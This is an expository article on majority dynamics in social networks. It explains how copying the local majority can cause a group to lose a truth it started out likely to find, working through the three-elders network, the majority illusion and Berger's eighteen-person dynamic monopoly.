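# Majority dynamics on networks: how copying the local majority can lose the truth

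## What is majority dynamics, and what would it mean to lose the truth?

Majority dynamics is a mathematical model of how opinions change in a social network. Each member of a group holds one of two opinions on some question. In each round, everyone looks at the opinions of a fixed set of acquaintances and adopts the one most of them hold. Mossel and Tamuz (2017) survey such models in *Opinion exchange dynamics*. They trace the study of majority dynamics to the 1940s and note that it appears in fields as different as biophysics, psychology and combinatorics.

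The model matters to social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, when one of the two opinions is true. If each member of a large group starts out more likely right than wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote will almost certainly pick the truth. Copying the local majority before the vote can prevent this. In *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size*, Berger (2018) proved that there are arbitrarily large networks in which eighteen people who start with the same opinion bring everyone else to it. If those eighteen are wrong, everyone ends up wrong, even if all the others started out right.

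The model is simple enough that we can prove exactly what copying does to a group's information, but it is not a realistic description of conversation. Mossel and Tamuz regard models of this kind as allegories at most, with very limited bearing on actual networks.

### The majority rule

A network consists of members and links. Each link joins two members, who are then neighbours, and it runs both ways: if Ada sees Ben's opinion, Ben sees Ada's. The number of neighbours a member has is that member's degree. Write the two opinions as +1 and −1, and let xᵢ(t) stand for the opinion of member i after t rounds, so that xᵢ(0) is the starting opinion. The majority rule is then

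xᵢ(t+1) = the sign of Σ xⱼ(t), where the sum runs over the neighbours j of i.

The sum is the number of neighbours who hold +1 minus the number who hold −1, so its sign is the majority opinion.

A member with an odd degree never faces a tie. With an even degree the sum may be zero, and by convention the member then keeps its current opinion. This is equivalent to counting oneself as an extra neighbour whenever the degree is even. One's own vote then breaks a tie but can't overturn a real majority, because a majority among an even number of neighbours leads by at least two votes. Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, allow either adding or removing oneself to make the number odd. Breaking ties with a coin toss would be a different model. Tamuz and Tessler (2013), in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*, point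 to infinite branching networks with even degrees above two, where coin tosses make some members change their minds infinitely often.

For example, in a group of five people, Ada, Ben and Cleo are all neighbours of one another, Dan is a neighbour of Cleo, and Eve's only neighbour is Dan. At the start, Ben and Cleo are wrong and the other three are right.

| Member | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
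|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ben, Cleo | right | wrong | wrong |
| Ben | Ada, Cleo | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Cleo | Ada, Ben, Dan | wrong | right | wrong |
| Dan | Cleo, Eve | right | right | right |
| Eve | Dan | right | right | right |

In the first round Ada sees two wrong neighbours and switches to the wrong answer. At the same moment Cleo sees Ada and Dan with the right answer and only Ben with the wrong one, so she switches to the right one. Ben and Dan each face a tie and keep their answers, and Eve copies Dan. In the second round Cleo sees that Ada has joined Ben, so she switches back to the wrong answer. After that nobody switches. The group started with a three-to-two majority for the truth and ended with a three-to-two majority against it.

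For all 32 possible starts of this network, the vote at the end matches the majority of the starting opinions of Ada, Ben and Cleo. Dan's and Eve's starting opinions never affect the result.

The table assumes synchronous updating, in which all members revise at the same moment, using their neighbours' opinions from the previous round. The alternative is one-at-a-time updating, where a single member revises at each step and the next one sees the result. The order may be random, or an adversary may choose it. In Tamuz and Tessler's model, each member revises when its own independent random clock rings. In a finite network, this amounts to picking one member at random at each step.

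The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the same five people start with the same opinions but revise one at a time. If Ada revises before Cleo, Ada sees two wrong neighbours and joins them, and the group ends three to two for the wrong answer, as before. If Cleo revises before Ada, Cleo switches to the right answer, Ben then sees two right neighbours and switches too, and all five end up right. If the order is random, the two cases are equally likely.

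### The truth and the direct vote

Let S be the true answer, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each member's starting opinion equals S with probability p, the initial accuracy, which is strictly between one half and one. The starting opinions are independent given S, so once you know S, learning that Ada starts out wrong doesn't change the probability that Ben does. Under synchronous updating, the network and the starting opinions completely determine all later opinions.

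Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, covers the case where the group votes at once, without any copying. Under the theorem, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and tends to one. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, remarks that the limit follows from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew, so Condorcet's contribution was the claim that a larger group always does better than a smaller one.

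At p = 0.6, a single person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 64.8% and a majority of five 68.3%. For large groups, we can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that the majority of n people is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). With p = 0.6 this bound is exp(−0.02n), which is about 2 in a billion for 1,001 voters, and the true probability is smaller.

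Copying makes the five-person network's final vote less accurate. That vote is in effect a vote of Ada, Ben and Cleo, so at p = 0.6 it is right 64.8% of the time, while a direct vote of all five would be right 68.3% of the time.

The theorem depends heavily on votes being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that real votes rarely are, even when cast in secret, because shared evidence, shared concepts and even a noisy room push voters' errors in the same direction. It concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is untenable for real groups. Mossel describes an extreme case in which everyone always votes alike and the common vote is right with probability p, so a million votes are no more likely to produce the right answer than one.

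That is a fair objection to applying Condorcet's theorem, but it concerns a different failure from the one here. In Mossel's case the information was poor from the beginning, and no method of counting could have improved it. In majority dynamics, Condorcet's conditions hold at the start, so the opinions are independent and, taken together, almost always point to the truth. The opinions become dependent only when people begin to copy each other, so if the truth is lost afterwards, copying is the cause.

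### How the copying ends

A network of n members has 2ⁿ possible states, and under synchronous updating each state determines the next, so the process must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat in a cycle. Goles and Olivos proved in 1980, and Poljak and Sůra proved independently, that the cycle's length is always one or two. Haslegrave and Cannings (2017) note in *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* that it isn't obvious that any constant limits the length. The result means that every member of a finite network eventually either keeps one opinion or alternates between the two every round. The proof tracks a count of disagreements between one round and the next, which can never rise. Mossel and Tamuz add that the process reaches this stage within as many rounds as the network has links.

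Opinions can alternate forever, as they do when two people who disagree are each other's only neighbour. Mossel gives the general version, a network with two sides in which every link connects one side to the other. If one side starts at +1 and the other at −1, the two sides swap opinions in every round.

Because of such cases, "the final opinion" needs a definition. Mossel and Tamuz define it as the opinion a member holds in even-numbered rounds once the cycle has begun. This loses no information, because the state in an even round determines the state in the next round.

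The two-way links are essential to the result. In *Del Loa al Sena*, slides looking back on decades of work, Goles contrasts symmetric networks with arbitrary ones, where long cycles can occur. The result fails even for three people in a ring who each copy only the person on their left, because a lone dissenting opinion travels round the ring and returns to its starting point every three rounds.

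The alternation disappears when members update one at a time. In a finite network with two-way links, every member eventually stops switching. Each switch leaves a member disagreeing with fewer neighbours, so it lowers the total number of linked pairs who disagree, and that number cannot fall below zero.

### Two ways to lose the truth

The final vote is a simple majority vote of all members, held after the copying has run. The most obvious way to lose the truth is for this vote to go wrong. Any small group will sometimes err, with or without copying, so the definition concerns a sequence of ever larger networks. The final vote loses the truth if its probability of error stays above some fixed positive number as the networks grow, while the error probability of a direct vote would shrink to zero. Mossel and colleagues pose the problem in this form.

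Tamuz and Tessler apply a more forgiving test than the vote, asking how well an ideal analyst could infer S from the final opinions. The analyst knows the network, the value of p and which member holds which opinion, and guesses the more probable value of S. They write δ(G, p) for the probability that this guess is wrong on the network G. If δ tends to zero as the networks grow, there is retention of information. Otherwise, no method can reliably recover the truth from the final opinions, however large the networks get.

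The analyst can count the votes, so if the final vote is reliable, the information has been retained. But the final vote can fail even when the information survives, as it does in a star-shaped network. One person, the hub, has 1,001 neighbours, each connected only to the hub. In the first round, all 1,001 adopt the hub's starting opinion, while the hub adopts the majority opinion among them. If the group votes at that point, it elects the hub's starting opinion, which at p = 0.6 is wrong 40% of the time, however big the star is. The analyst can instead use the hub's current opinion, which is the majority of 1,001 independent opinions and is wrong in at most about two cases in a billion.

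One round later, all the outer members hold the result of that direct vote and the hub is back at its original opinion, so the final vote is excellent. A star therefore loses the truth only if the group votes after an odd number of rounds. Under the even-round convention, it passes both tests.

In Berger's networks, the analyst can't recover the truth this way. When the eighteen agree, everybody ends up with their opinion, and nobody like the hub holds a record of what the others once thought. If the eighteen were wrong, both the vote and the analyst will be wrong.

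### Extra supporters never hurt

Switching one person's starting opinion from wrong to right can never tip the outcome of majority dynamics towards the wrong opinion. If one member starts at +1 instead of −1 and everyone else starts as before, anyone who would have seen a majority for +1 in the first round still sees one. The members who hold +1 after that round therefore include all those who would have held it anyway. The same reasoning applies to the second round, every later round, and the final vote. Mossel and colleagues call this property monotonicity. It also holds when members update one at a time, provided the order of revision stays the same. In the five-person network, if Cleo had started with the right opinion, Ben would have been the only one who was wrong and would have switched in the first round.

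Mossel and colleagues combine monotonicity with fairness, which means that the process treats the two opinions alike, so reversing every starting opinion reverses the outcome. From these two properties they show that, at every round, each member is right with probability at least p, the initial accuracy, which makes the loss of truth seem stranger. For any given member and round, the probability of being right can be plotted as a curve against p. When p is one half, fairness makes this probability at least one half. An inequality due to Efron and Stein shows that wherever the curve meets the diagonal, it is at least as steep as the diagonal, so it never falls below the diagonal as p rises from one half.

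Individuals can still go from right to wrong in a particular run, as Ada did, but on average they do not get worse, so the expected number of right opinions in the group never falls below pn. The group can still lose the truth because its members' opinions stop being independent. In the star after one round, each of the 1,001 outer members is still right with probability 0.6, but they all hold the same opinion, so their 1,001 votes carry no more evidence than one.

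## How can a few people mislead a group in which most are right?

A few people can mislead a group if everyone else listens to them and they all happen to start out wrong. Mossel and colleagues describe a network in which this happens with a fixed probability, however large the network is. They offer it as a simpler alternative to Berger's networks, and its parts are small enough to work through by hand.

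### Three elders and many groups of four

The layout depends on the initial accuracy, here p = 2/3. Three people, called the elders, are neighbours of everyone in n separate groups of four. The four people in a group are all neighbours of one another, but there are no links between groups or between elders. Group members also count their own opinion, so each follows the majority of seven opinions, three from the elders and four from the group. Two extra people keep the totals odd. One has only the elders as neighbours, and the other has no neighbours and never changes opinion. With 1,000 groups, the network has 4,005 people.

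The four members of each group all see the same seven opinions, so they agree with each other after one round. From then on, their own four votes are a majority of the seven, and the group keeps its answer whatever the elders' opinions are.

Suppose all three elders start out wrong, which has probability 1/27. One wrong member in a group is then enough to give the wrong answer four of the seven votes. A group avoids this only if all four of its members start out right, which has probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81. So about 80% of groups (65/81) turn wrong in the first round.

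In that same round, the elders see everyone else's starting opinions. Two thirds of those are right, so the elders switch to the right answer, but too late to help. In the second round, each wrong group sees three right elders, outvotes them with its own four members and stays wrong. The elders now see a population that is 80% wrong, and they switch back. In the third round, the groups that are still right see three wrong elders and outvote them in the same way. The person who listens only to the elders copies each of their switches one round late, and after the third round nobody changes again. The published proof leaves out the elders' brief switch, which doesn't affect the result. The vote comes out wrong whether the group holds it after one round or after a hundred, whereas in the star-shaped network the result depended on when the vote was held.

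If only two elders start out wrong, a group goes wrong only when at least two of its members are also wrong. That happens in 33 groups out of 81, less than half, so the right answer keeps its majority. The elders adopt the right answer in the first round and keep it.

| Elders who start wrong | Probability | Wrong members needed to tip a group | Groups that turn wrong | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
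| 0 | 8/27 | 4 | 1 in 81 (1%) | right |
| 1 | 12/27 | 3 | 9 in 81 (11%) | right |
| 2 | 6/27 | 2 | 33 in 81 (41%) | right |
| 3 | 1/27 | 1 | 65 in 81 (80%) | wrong |

These shares are expected values, but with many groups the actual shares will be very close to them. The failure rate of the final vote therefore tends to 1/27, or 3.7%. A direct vote among 4,005 people would fail with probability below 1 in 10⁹⁶, by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding more groups makes the direct vote even more reliable, but the failure rate of the final vote stays near 3.7% because every new group listens to the same three elders.

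Mossel and colleagues give the design for any p at which 1/(1 − p) is a whole number. The network has 1/(1 − p) elders, and each group has one more member than there are elders. The probability that all the elders start out wrong is 1 in 256 at p = 3/4 and 1 in 10 billion at p = 0.9. The theorem shows that the risk doesn't vanish as the network grows, but the risk can still be tiny.

The effect can also be large. If we keep the network of three elders and groups of four but lower p to 0.6, two wrong elders tip 52% of the groups. The final vote then matches the majority of the elders' three starting opinions, so in a large network it is right 64.8% of the time, and the starting opinions of thousands of other people make no difference.

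### How independent errors become shared

Each group member adopts the majority of seven independent opinions. At p = 2/3, this raises each member's chance of being right from 66.7% to 82.7%, but the final vote is still much less reliable than a direct vote.

The elders can mislead the network because three of the seven opinions counted in every group are theirs. An ordinary member who starts out wrong can spread the error to three other people in the first round, while an elder's initial error enters the count in all 1,000 groups. Ordinary members' errors average out across many groups, but the elders' errors can't because there are only three elders. If the number of elders grew with the network, they would almost never all be wrong at once. This is why the theorem of Mossel and colleagues on social types requires that many people share every kind of position.

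One measure of the independence the group has lost is the correlation between the opinions of two people in different groups, given the true answer. After one round it is about 0.25, whether there are ten groups or ten million. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that which one applies depends on the causal network through which people form their opinions. The distinction matters in the elders' network, where the groups' answers are independent of each other given both the true answer and the elders' starting opinions, but not given the true answer alone.

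Jury theorists have long studied this kind of dependence, usually when it comes from an outside source such as an opinion leader or an advertising campaign. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews this work. Boland and others showed in 1989 that a single highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group becomes. Pivato showed in 2017 that large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows, but in the elders' network it doesn't. In economics, *What do leaders know?* (2013) credits Bala and Goyal with the notion of a "Royal Family", a group whose behaviour everybody else observes.

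But correlation alone does not make a vote fail. According to Braha and de Aguiar's review, Kaniovski found that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. In the elders' network, for example, when two elders are wrong instead of none, their errors reach every group and raise the share of wrong groups from 1% to 41%, but the vote still comes out right. The vote fails only when the shared errors push the wrong answer past one half, which takes all three elders at p = 2/3 and two at p = 0.6.

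The elders follow the same rule as everyone else and change their minds after one round. Their influence comes entirely from what they believed at the start, when the groups were still undecided. The leaders in Braha and de Aguiar's own model, by contrast, never change their minds. The other voters start with no information and repeatedly copy, or deliberately oppose, one randomly chosen person at a time. In simulations, networks dominated by highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks did, while rings produced weaker correlations and more accurate majorities. The copying rule differs from majority dynamics, so these simulations don't test the elders' example, but they point to the same mechanism, in which people whom many others consult act as a common source.

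### A wrong vote from which the truth is still recoverable

When the three elders are wrong, 80% of the groups end up wrong and stay that way. An analyst who knows the network and knows that p = 2/3 can still recover the truth. Mossel and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows by calculation from the shares in the table above.

Suppose the analyst counts the groups that hold −1 at the end. If the true answer is +1, these groups are wrong, and their share will be close to 1, 9, 33 or 65 in 81, depending on how many elders started out wrong. If the true answer is −1, these groups are right, and their share will be close to 80, 72, 48 or 16 in 81, all of which differ from the first four values.

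| Share of groups holding −1 | True answer | Elders who started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 81 (1%) | +1 | 0 |
| 9 in 81 (11%) | +1 | 1 |
| 16 in 81 (20%) | −1 | 3 |
| 33 in 81 (41%) | +1 | 2 |
| 48 in 81 (59%) | −1 | 2 |
| 65 in 81 (80%) | +1 | 3 |
| 72 in 81 (89%) | −1 | 1 |
| 80 in 81 (99%) | −1 | 0 |

So the analyst finds the closest share in the table. The majority is right if that share is 59%, 89% or 99%, and wrong if it is 80%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a mistake with 5,000 groups is below 1 in 100 million. At p = 2/3 the elders' network therefore passes Tamuz and Tessler's test, which is whether the network retains the information, but fails the test of the final vote.

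In the elders' network, the analyst should guess −1 when 59% support it, +1 when support for −1 rises to 80%, and −1 again at 89%. Mossel and Tamuz, in their argument that Berger's networks lose the truth, describe the best estimate as monotone, meaning that extra votes for an answer never count against it, but in the elders' network they can.

This is not very reassuring, because the analyst needs to know p. Three wrong elders produce an 80% majority for −1 at p = 2/3 when the truth is +1, but one wrong elder produces the same majority at p ≈ 0.584 when the truth is −1. Someone who didn't know p couldn't tell these two cases apart.

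Even an analyst who knows p cannot always recover the truth. In the same network at p ≈ 0.6245, three wrong elders lead to an 85% majority for the wrong answer, and one wrong elder leads to an 85% majority for the right one. One wrong elder is much more likely than three, so the analyst should trust the majority, but will be mistaken about 5% of the time however many groups there are. At that value of p the network fails both tests. The truth is recoverable at p = 2/3 because eight numbers happen to differ, which the layout of the network does not guarantee.

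### The majority illusion

In the first round, the groups show what network scientists call a majority illusion, in which most of a person's neighbours hold an opinion that most of the population does not. When the three elders start out wrong, about a third of the population is wrong, but 80% of the group members see a wrong majority among the seven opinions they count, including their own. If they counted only the other six, 70% would still see one.

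*The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2016) introduced the term. It illustrates the effect with a network of 14 people, three of whom have a trait such as red hair. If those three are in the right positions, each of the other 11 sees the trait in at least half of their neighbours. If a different three people in the same network have the trait, none of the remaining 11 does.

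The illusion arises because each person appears in as many samples as they have neighbours, so a person with 100 neighbours appears in 50 times as many samples as a person with two. The elders are an extreme case, because they are three people out of 4,005 but supply three of the seven opinions that each group member counts.

Lerman and colleagues tested how large the effect can get by generating networks of 10,000 members in which a few people have very many neighbours and most have few. They gave 5% of members the trait, then used swaps to move it towards people with more neighbours. In the networks with the most unequal numbers of neighbours, 60% to 80% of members saw the trait in more than half of their neighbours. The illusion was stronger when well-connected people had the trait, when well-connected people were linked mainly to poorly connected ones, and when the numbers of neighbours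 were more unequal. It was much weaker in random networks, where nobody has far more neighbours than average.

Lerman and colleagues also used six real networks, including email at the company Enron, mutual followers on Twitter and links between political blogs. In the most susceptible of these, up to 60% or 70% of members saw the trait in most of their contacts when only 20% of members had it. The researchers again assigned the trait themselves and moved it towards the well-connected members, so the figures show how far these networks could mislead people, not what anyone in them believed. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives another hypothetical example, using the real network of a karate club with 34 members. If eight particular members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends.

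*Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks* (Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence for real traits. It compares how common each hashtag was overall in a part of Twitter with how common it was among the accounts that a typical user followed. Most of the popular hashtags looked more common than they were. The analysis shows that this happens when people with many followers tend to use the hashtag and those who see it follow few other accounts. A group member in the elders' network is in a similar position, with only seven opinions to count, three of them from the elders. The study measured what people could see but did not test whether it changed their minds.

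Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi (2025) point out in *On the graph theory of majority illusions* that, in majority dynamics, if more than half of a group is under a majority illusion, one round of copying reverses the group's majority. When the elders look at the groups in the second round, they are under no illusion, because most people now hold the wrong answer.

Venema-Los and her co-authors also prove that in any network, some arrangement of two opinions gives most members a misleading view, if seeing a tie counts as misleading when the population has a clear majority. Under the stricter definition, in which ties don't count, some networks have no such arrangement, including those in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour.

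A misleading arrangement can exist and still be unlikely to arise. Lerman and colleagues got their large effects by deliberately giving the trait to well-connected people. In the jury setting, starting opinions don't depend on position in the network, so the well-connected can only be wrong together by chance. This can easily happen with three well-connected people, but almost never with 300.

*Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem to this effect. Suppose starting opinions are independent and equally accurate, as they are here, and the proportion of pairs of members within two steps of each other shrinks to zero as the network grows. Then the probability that most members are under a majority illusion also shrinks to zero. The proof uses the fact that each member's probability of seeing a wrong majority is below one half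 by some fixed margin, however many neighbours they have. Two members with no neighbour in common see entirely separate opinions, so their mistakes are independent. If nearly all pairs are like that, the share of misled members stays close to its average, which is less than half.

The elders' network violates the condition as badly as possible, because any two group members have all three elders in common. The star, which the paper names as an exception, also violates it, because all the other members share the hub as a neighbour. The theorem also requires opinions to be unrelated to position in the network. The paper models a network in which members have very unequal numbers of neighbours, and everyone with more than ten neighbours holds one opinion while everyone else holds the other. For one choice of the model's parameters, the probability that most members are under the illusion tends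 to one.

For majority dynamics, the theorem covers only the first round. By the second round, each member's opinion depends on the starting opinions of their neighbours' neighbours, so two people's opinions can depend on the same person's starting opinion even if the two are four steps apart. This distance grows by two steps with each further round.

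## How can eighteen people convert a network of any size?

The eighteen people in Berger's networks form a dynamic monopoly, which means that if they all start with the same opinion, everyone ends up with it, whatever the others start with. The three elders don't form one, because about a fifth of the groups in their network keep the right answer even when all three elders start out wrong.

The question of how small such a set can be comes from computer science. *Contamination and Decontamination in Majority-Based Systems* (Flocchini, 2008) describes networks of processors that keep copies of the same data and settle inconsistencies by a local majority vote. The vote can repair a faulty processor, but it can also corrupt a sound one if most of its neighbours are faulty. In these networks, a dynamic monopoly is a set of faults that eventually corrupts the entire system. *Size bounds for dynamic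 monopolies* (Peleg, 1998) examines how the smallest possible size of a dynamic monopoly depends on the number of members in the network.

### Why a steady conquest takes many people

Peleg proved a lower bound on the size of monopolies that spread steadily, meaning that nobody who holds the monopoly's opinion ever gives it up. Flocchini reports that in most versions of the majority rule, the size of such a monopoly must be at least proportional to the square root of the network's size.

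A short counting argument gives the bound for the rule used here. Berger calls the monopoly's opinion white and the other one black. Suppose k members start white, everyone else starts black, and no white member ever turns black. Each of the k starters must have at least as many white neighbours as black ones to stay white in the first round. A starter has at most k − 1 white neighbours, because there are only k − 1 other starters, so it can have at most k − 1 black neighbours. At most k(k − 1) links therefore join a white member to a black one at the start.

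A black member turns white only if more than half of their neighbours are white, so each conversion removes more white–black links than it creates. The number of these links falls by at least one with each convert, and the spread stops when none are left. So the k starters can convert at most k(k − 1) others, and a network they convert completely has at most k + k(k − 1) = k² members. Converting a network of a million people in this way takes at least 1,000 starters.

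*Tight Bounds on the Minimum Size of a Dynamic Monopoly* (Zehmakan, 2019) describes a network that reaches this bound exactly. With a million members, it has 1,000 people who are all neighbours of one another, and each of them also has 999 followers who have no other neighbour. If the 1,000 start white and the followers start black, each of the 1,000 has 999 white neighbours and 999 black ones, and stays white because of the tie. All the followers turn white in the first round.

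Berger's answer to Peleg's question first appeared in 1999. Berger proved that for every number n there is a network with more than n members in which eighteen people form a dynamic monopoly. Fifteen of the eighteen turn black in the first round, so the conquest isn't steady and the result doesn't contradict the square-root bound.

Berger did not prove that eighteen is the smallest possible number. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) still gives eighteen as the size of the monopoly.

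### How Berger builds the networks

Berger builds all the networks from one small, fixed network. Berger replaces each member with n copies, except the eighteen starters and one other person, labeled q. Increasing n makes the network as large as desired.

The links follow those in the small network. If two copied members were neighbours there, their copies are neighbours within each set, but no links join different sets. If a copied member was a neighbour of a member who was not copied, all n copies are neighbours of that member. The layout resembles the elders' network.

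A copied member has the same small number of neighbours however large n is. Most of the single members are linked to every copy of certain members, so they gain neighbours as the network grows.

Suppose the eighteen start white and everyone else starts black. All n copies of a member begin with the same opinion and see the same pattern of opinions around them, so they always agree. This lets Berger follow the whole network in a table with one column for each member of the small network. The table is the same for every n. Berger points out that this independence from n is a special property of the small network, since in general copying members can change how opinions evolve.

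### The first two rounds

In the first round, fifteen of the eighteen turn black, because most of their neighbours are copied members, who all started black. At the same time, about three quarters of the copied members turn white, because more than half of their few neighbours are among the eighteen. This leaves most of the network white, even though most of the eighteen are now black.

In the second round, the fifteen see their newly white neighbours and turn white again. The remaining quarter of the copied members and q, who were black until now, also turn white. But the copied members who turned white in the first round go back to black, because they had been following the eighteen, most of whom were black by then.

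The star-shaped network can alternate in the same way. If the hub starts white, it can turn any number of others white in every odd round, but nobody there stays white.

Berger's networks begin in much the same way, with some members white in odd rounds and others in even rounds, but here more and more members become white in both. The proof has to show that this happens and that it continues until every member is white in every round.

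### Why white never loses ground

After round 2, the eighteen who started white are all white again, and others have joined them. By monotonicity, adding white members in one round never removes any from later rounds. So everyone who is white after round 1 is white again after round 3, everyone who is white after round 2 is white again after round 4, and so on.

In *Democratic Consensus and the Local Majority Rule*, Mustafa and Pekeč (2000) prove a form of monotonicity that also lets one compare a run with itself at two different times, as Berger does here.

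Each member of the network is white after round 1 or round 2, and in at least every second round from then on. Berger calls this blinking. A member who is white in two successive rounds stays white, because a member who is white in an odd round is white in all later odd rounds, and the same is true of even rounds.

The rest of the proof depends on one lemma. If at least half of a blinking person's neighbours are permanently white, that person becomes permanently white too. Because they blink, they will be white within the next two rounds. They then stay white, because black can at most tie among their neighbours, and people keep their current opinion in a tie.

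The lemma would fail without the blinking, because a black member with exactly half of their neighbours white faces a tie and stays black. Blinking ensures that everyone turns white at some point, and they then stay white as long as at least half of their neighbours are white.

### The order of conquest

Three of the eighteen, called the anchors here, start white and never turn black. They have no copied neighbours, because many black copies would have outvoted their white neighbours in the first round. At least half of each anchor's neighbours are the other two anchors, so each anchor has at most four neighbours and the three keep one another white.

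Four other single members, q and three more of the eighteen, become permanently white in round 2. In a large network these four have thousands of neighbours, yet a few links to the anchors are enough to decide their opinions. Berger's table can be the same for every n only if their copied neighbours divide equally between those who are white in odd rounds and those who are white in even rounds. The two halves then cancel out in every round, however many copies there are, so the few single neighbours determine the majority, and the anchors make it white.

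White then spreads back and forth between single and copied members, as each group that becomes permanently white brings someone else's neighbours to at least half permanently white. The seven single members who are now permanently white make up at least half the neighbours of two kinds of copied member, so all n copies of both kinds become permanently white in round 3. These copies then make another of the eighteen and another kind of copied member permanently white in round 4.

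| By round | Single members permanently white (of 19) | Copied members permanently white |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 8 | 11% |
| 6 | 11 | 21% |
| 8 | 13 | 36% |
| 10 | 15 | 54% |
| 12 | 15 | 61% |
| 14 | 17 | 68% |
| 16 | 17 | 75% |
| 18 | 19 | 82% |
| 20 | 19 | all |

Two of the eighteen become permanently white only in round 18, after more than 80% of the copied members have done so. The last copied members follow in rounds 19 and 20. Converting the whole network takes twenty rounds, whether it has a hundred members or a billion.

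This is the worst case for white, because everyone outside the eighteen started black. If some of them start white instead, then by monotonicity everyone who is white in a given round of Berger's table is still white in that round. So the whole network is white after twenty rounds, whatever the others started with. The majority rule treats the two opinions alike, so if the eighteen start black, they turn everyone black in the same way.

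### What this does to the truth

In the jury setting, each person starts out right with probability p. The whole network ends up wrong if all eighteen start out wrong, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁸, and right if all eighteen start out right, which has probability p¹⁸. An analyst therefore can't tell from unanimous final opinions alone whether everyone is right or wrong.

This limits how accurate any method of inference can be. Suppose everyone ends at +1 and the analyst guesses that the truth is +1. The guess is wrong whenever the truth is −1 and all eighteen started out wrong, which happens with probability ½(1 − p)¹⁸ because the truth is −1 half the time. A guess of −1 is wrong whenever the truth is +1 and all eighteen started out right, which is even more likely. Either way, this outcome adds at least ½(1 − p)¹⁸ to the probability of error. By the same reasoning, the outcome in which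 everyone ends at −1 adds at least as much again. Any method of inference therefore errs with probability at least (1 − p)¹⁸.

The bound doesn't depend on n, so the probability of error can't tend to zero as the network grows, and there is no retention of information. The argument also doesn't assume that extra votes for an answer always count in its favour, an assumption Mossel and Tamuz make in their treatment of Berger's networks.

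The bound is about 2.7 in a million at p = 0.51, 7 in 100 million at p = 0.6, and 1 in a billion billion at p = 0.9. It hardly matters for a small group, where a direct vote goes wrong more often than that. But the error of a direct vote keeps shrinking as the group grows. At p = 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality puts it below 7 in 100 million with 825 voters and below 1 in 10⁸⁶ with 10,000. After the copying, the probability of error stays above the bound even with a billion members.

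Berger's theorem gives only a lower bound, (1 − p)¹⁸, on the probability that these networks end in unanimous error. At p = 0.6, the eighteen agree with each other in only about one in 10,000 starts, and the theorem doesn't cover the other starts. Some of them may also end in unanimous error, for instance when seventeen of the eighteen are wrong and enough people outside the group are wrong too, so the true probability could be much higher.

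At p = 2/3, the failure rate of the final vote in the elders' network is about 14 million times this bound. But an observer can still recover the truth in that network by comparing the share of groups on each side, while a unanimous network has no shares to compare.

### Other rules for ties

The proof relies on people keeping their opinion in a tie. Flocchini lists three alternative rules, in which a tied member switches, always chooses white or always chooses black. If ties always went to black, for example, a member with exactly half of their neighbours permanently white would no longer be safe, and the lemma would fail.

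Berger avoids this by building a network in which everyone has an odd number of neighbours, so ties can't happen. The construction takes any of the original networks and adds a second copy, so that everyone has a twin. It then links each person who has an even number of neighbours to their twin.

If the eighteen and their eighteen twins start white and everyone else starts black, twins hold the same opinion in every round. A link to your twin therefore works like counting yourself as an extra neighbour, which is equivalent to the original rule for ties. Each half of the new network behaves exactly as the original did, so everyone is white after twenty rounds.

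This makes a monopoly of thirty-six people, which works under any rule for ties. The probability that all thirty-six start out wrong is much smaller, about 5 in a million billion at p = 0.6, but it still doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### What if people need more than a bare majority?

Members might resist a small monopoly by requiring more evidence before adopting its opinion. Berger considers a rule under which a member turns white only if the share of white neighbours exceeds a threshold above one half. Otherwise the member turns black, even if they were white before.

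Berger proves that if the threshold is three quarters or more, a monopoly of k people can convert a network only if the network has fewer than k² members. A monopoly in a network of a million members must therefore have more than 1,000 people. The proof is similar to the counting argument for steady conquests, but it has to allow for people who change back and forth.

Berger counts only the people who have been white in two successive rounds at some point so far. We can call them the settled members, although they may later turn black again. The number of settled members plus the number of links between them and everyone else starts below k² and never rises.

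1. After the first round, the settled members are those starters who stayed white. Let m be their number. Each has at most k − m neighbours among the other starters, the ones who turned black. Each also has fewer than k − 1 neighbours who weren't starters, since more than three quarters of their neighbours were white at the start. So the total is less than m + m(2k − m − 1), which equals k² − (k − m)² and is therefore at most k². (If no starter stayed white, the total is simply zero.)

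2. Suppose someone becomes settled in a later round. They have been white twice in a row, so more than three quarters of their neighbours were white in one round and more than three quarters in the next. These two sets of neighbours must overlap, and the overlap contains more than half of all the neighbours. Everyone in the overlap was white twice in a row and had therefore already settled. The newcomer adds one to the number of settled members but removes at least one more link from the count than they add, so the total doesn't rise.

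3. If everyone eventually turns white for good, everyone becomes settled and no links to unsettled members remain. The total is then simply the size of the network. Since it was below k² at the beginning, the network has fewer than k² members.

The second step shows why a bare majority offers no such protection. Just over half of your neighbours can be white in each of two consecutive rounds, with almost none of them white in both. The blinking members of Berger's eighteen take turns being white, so a person can see two white majorities in a row that have very few neighbours in common.

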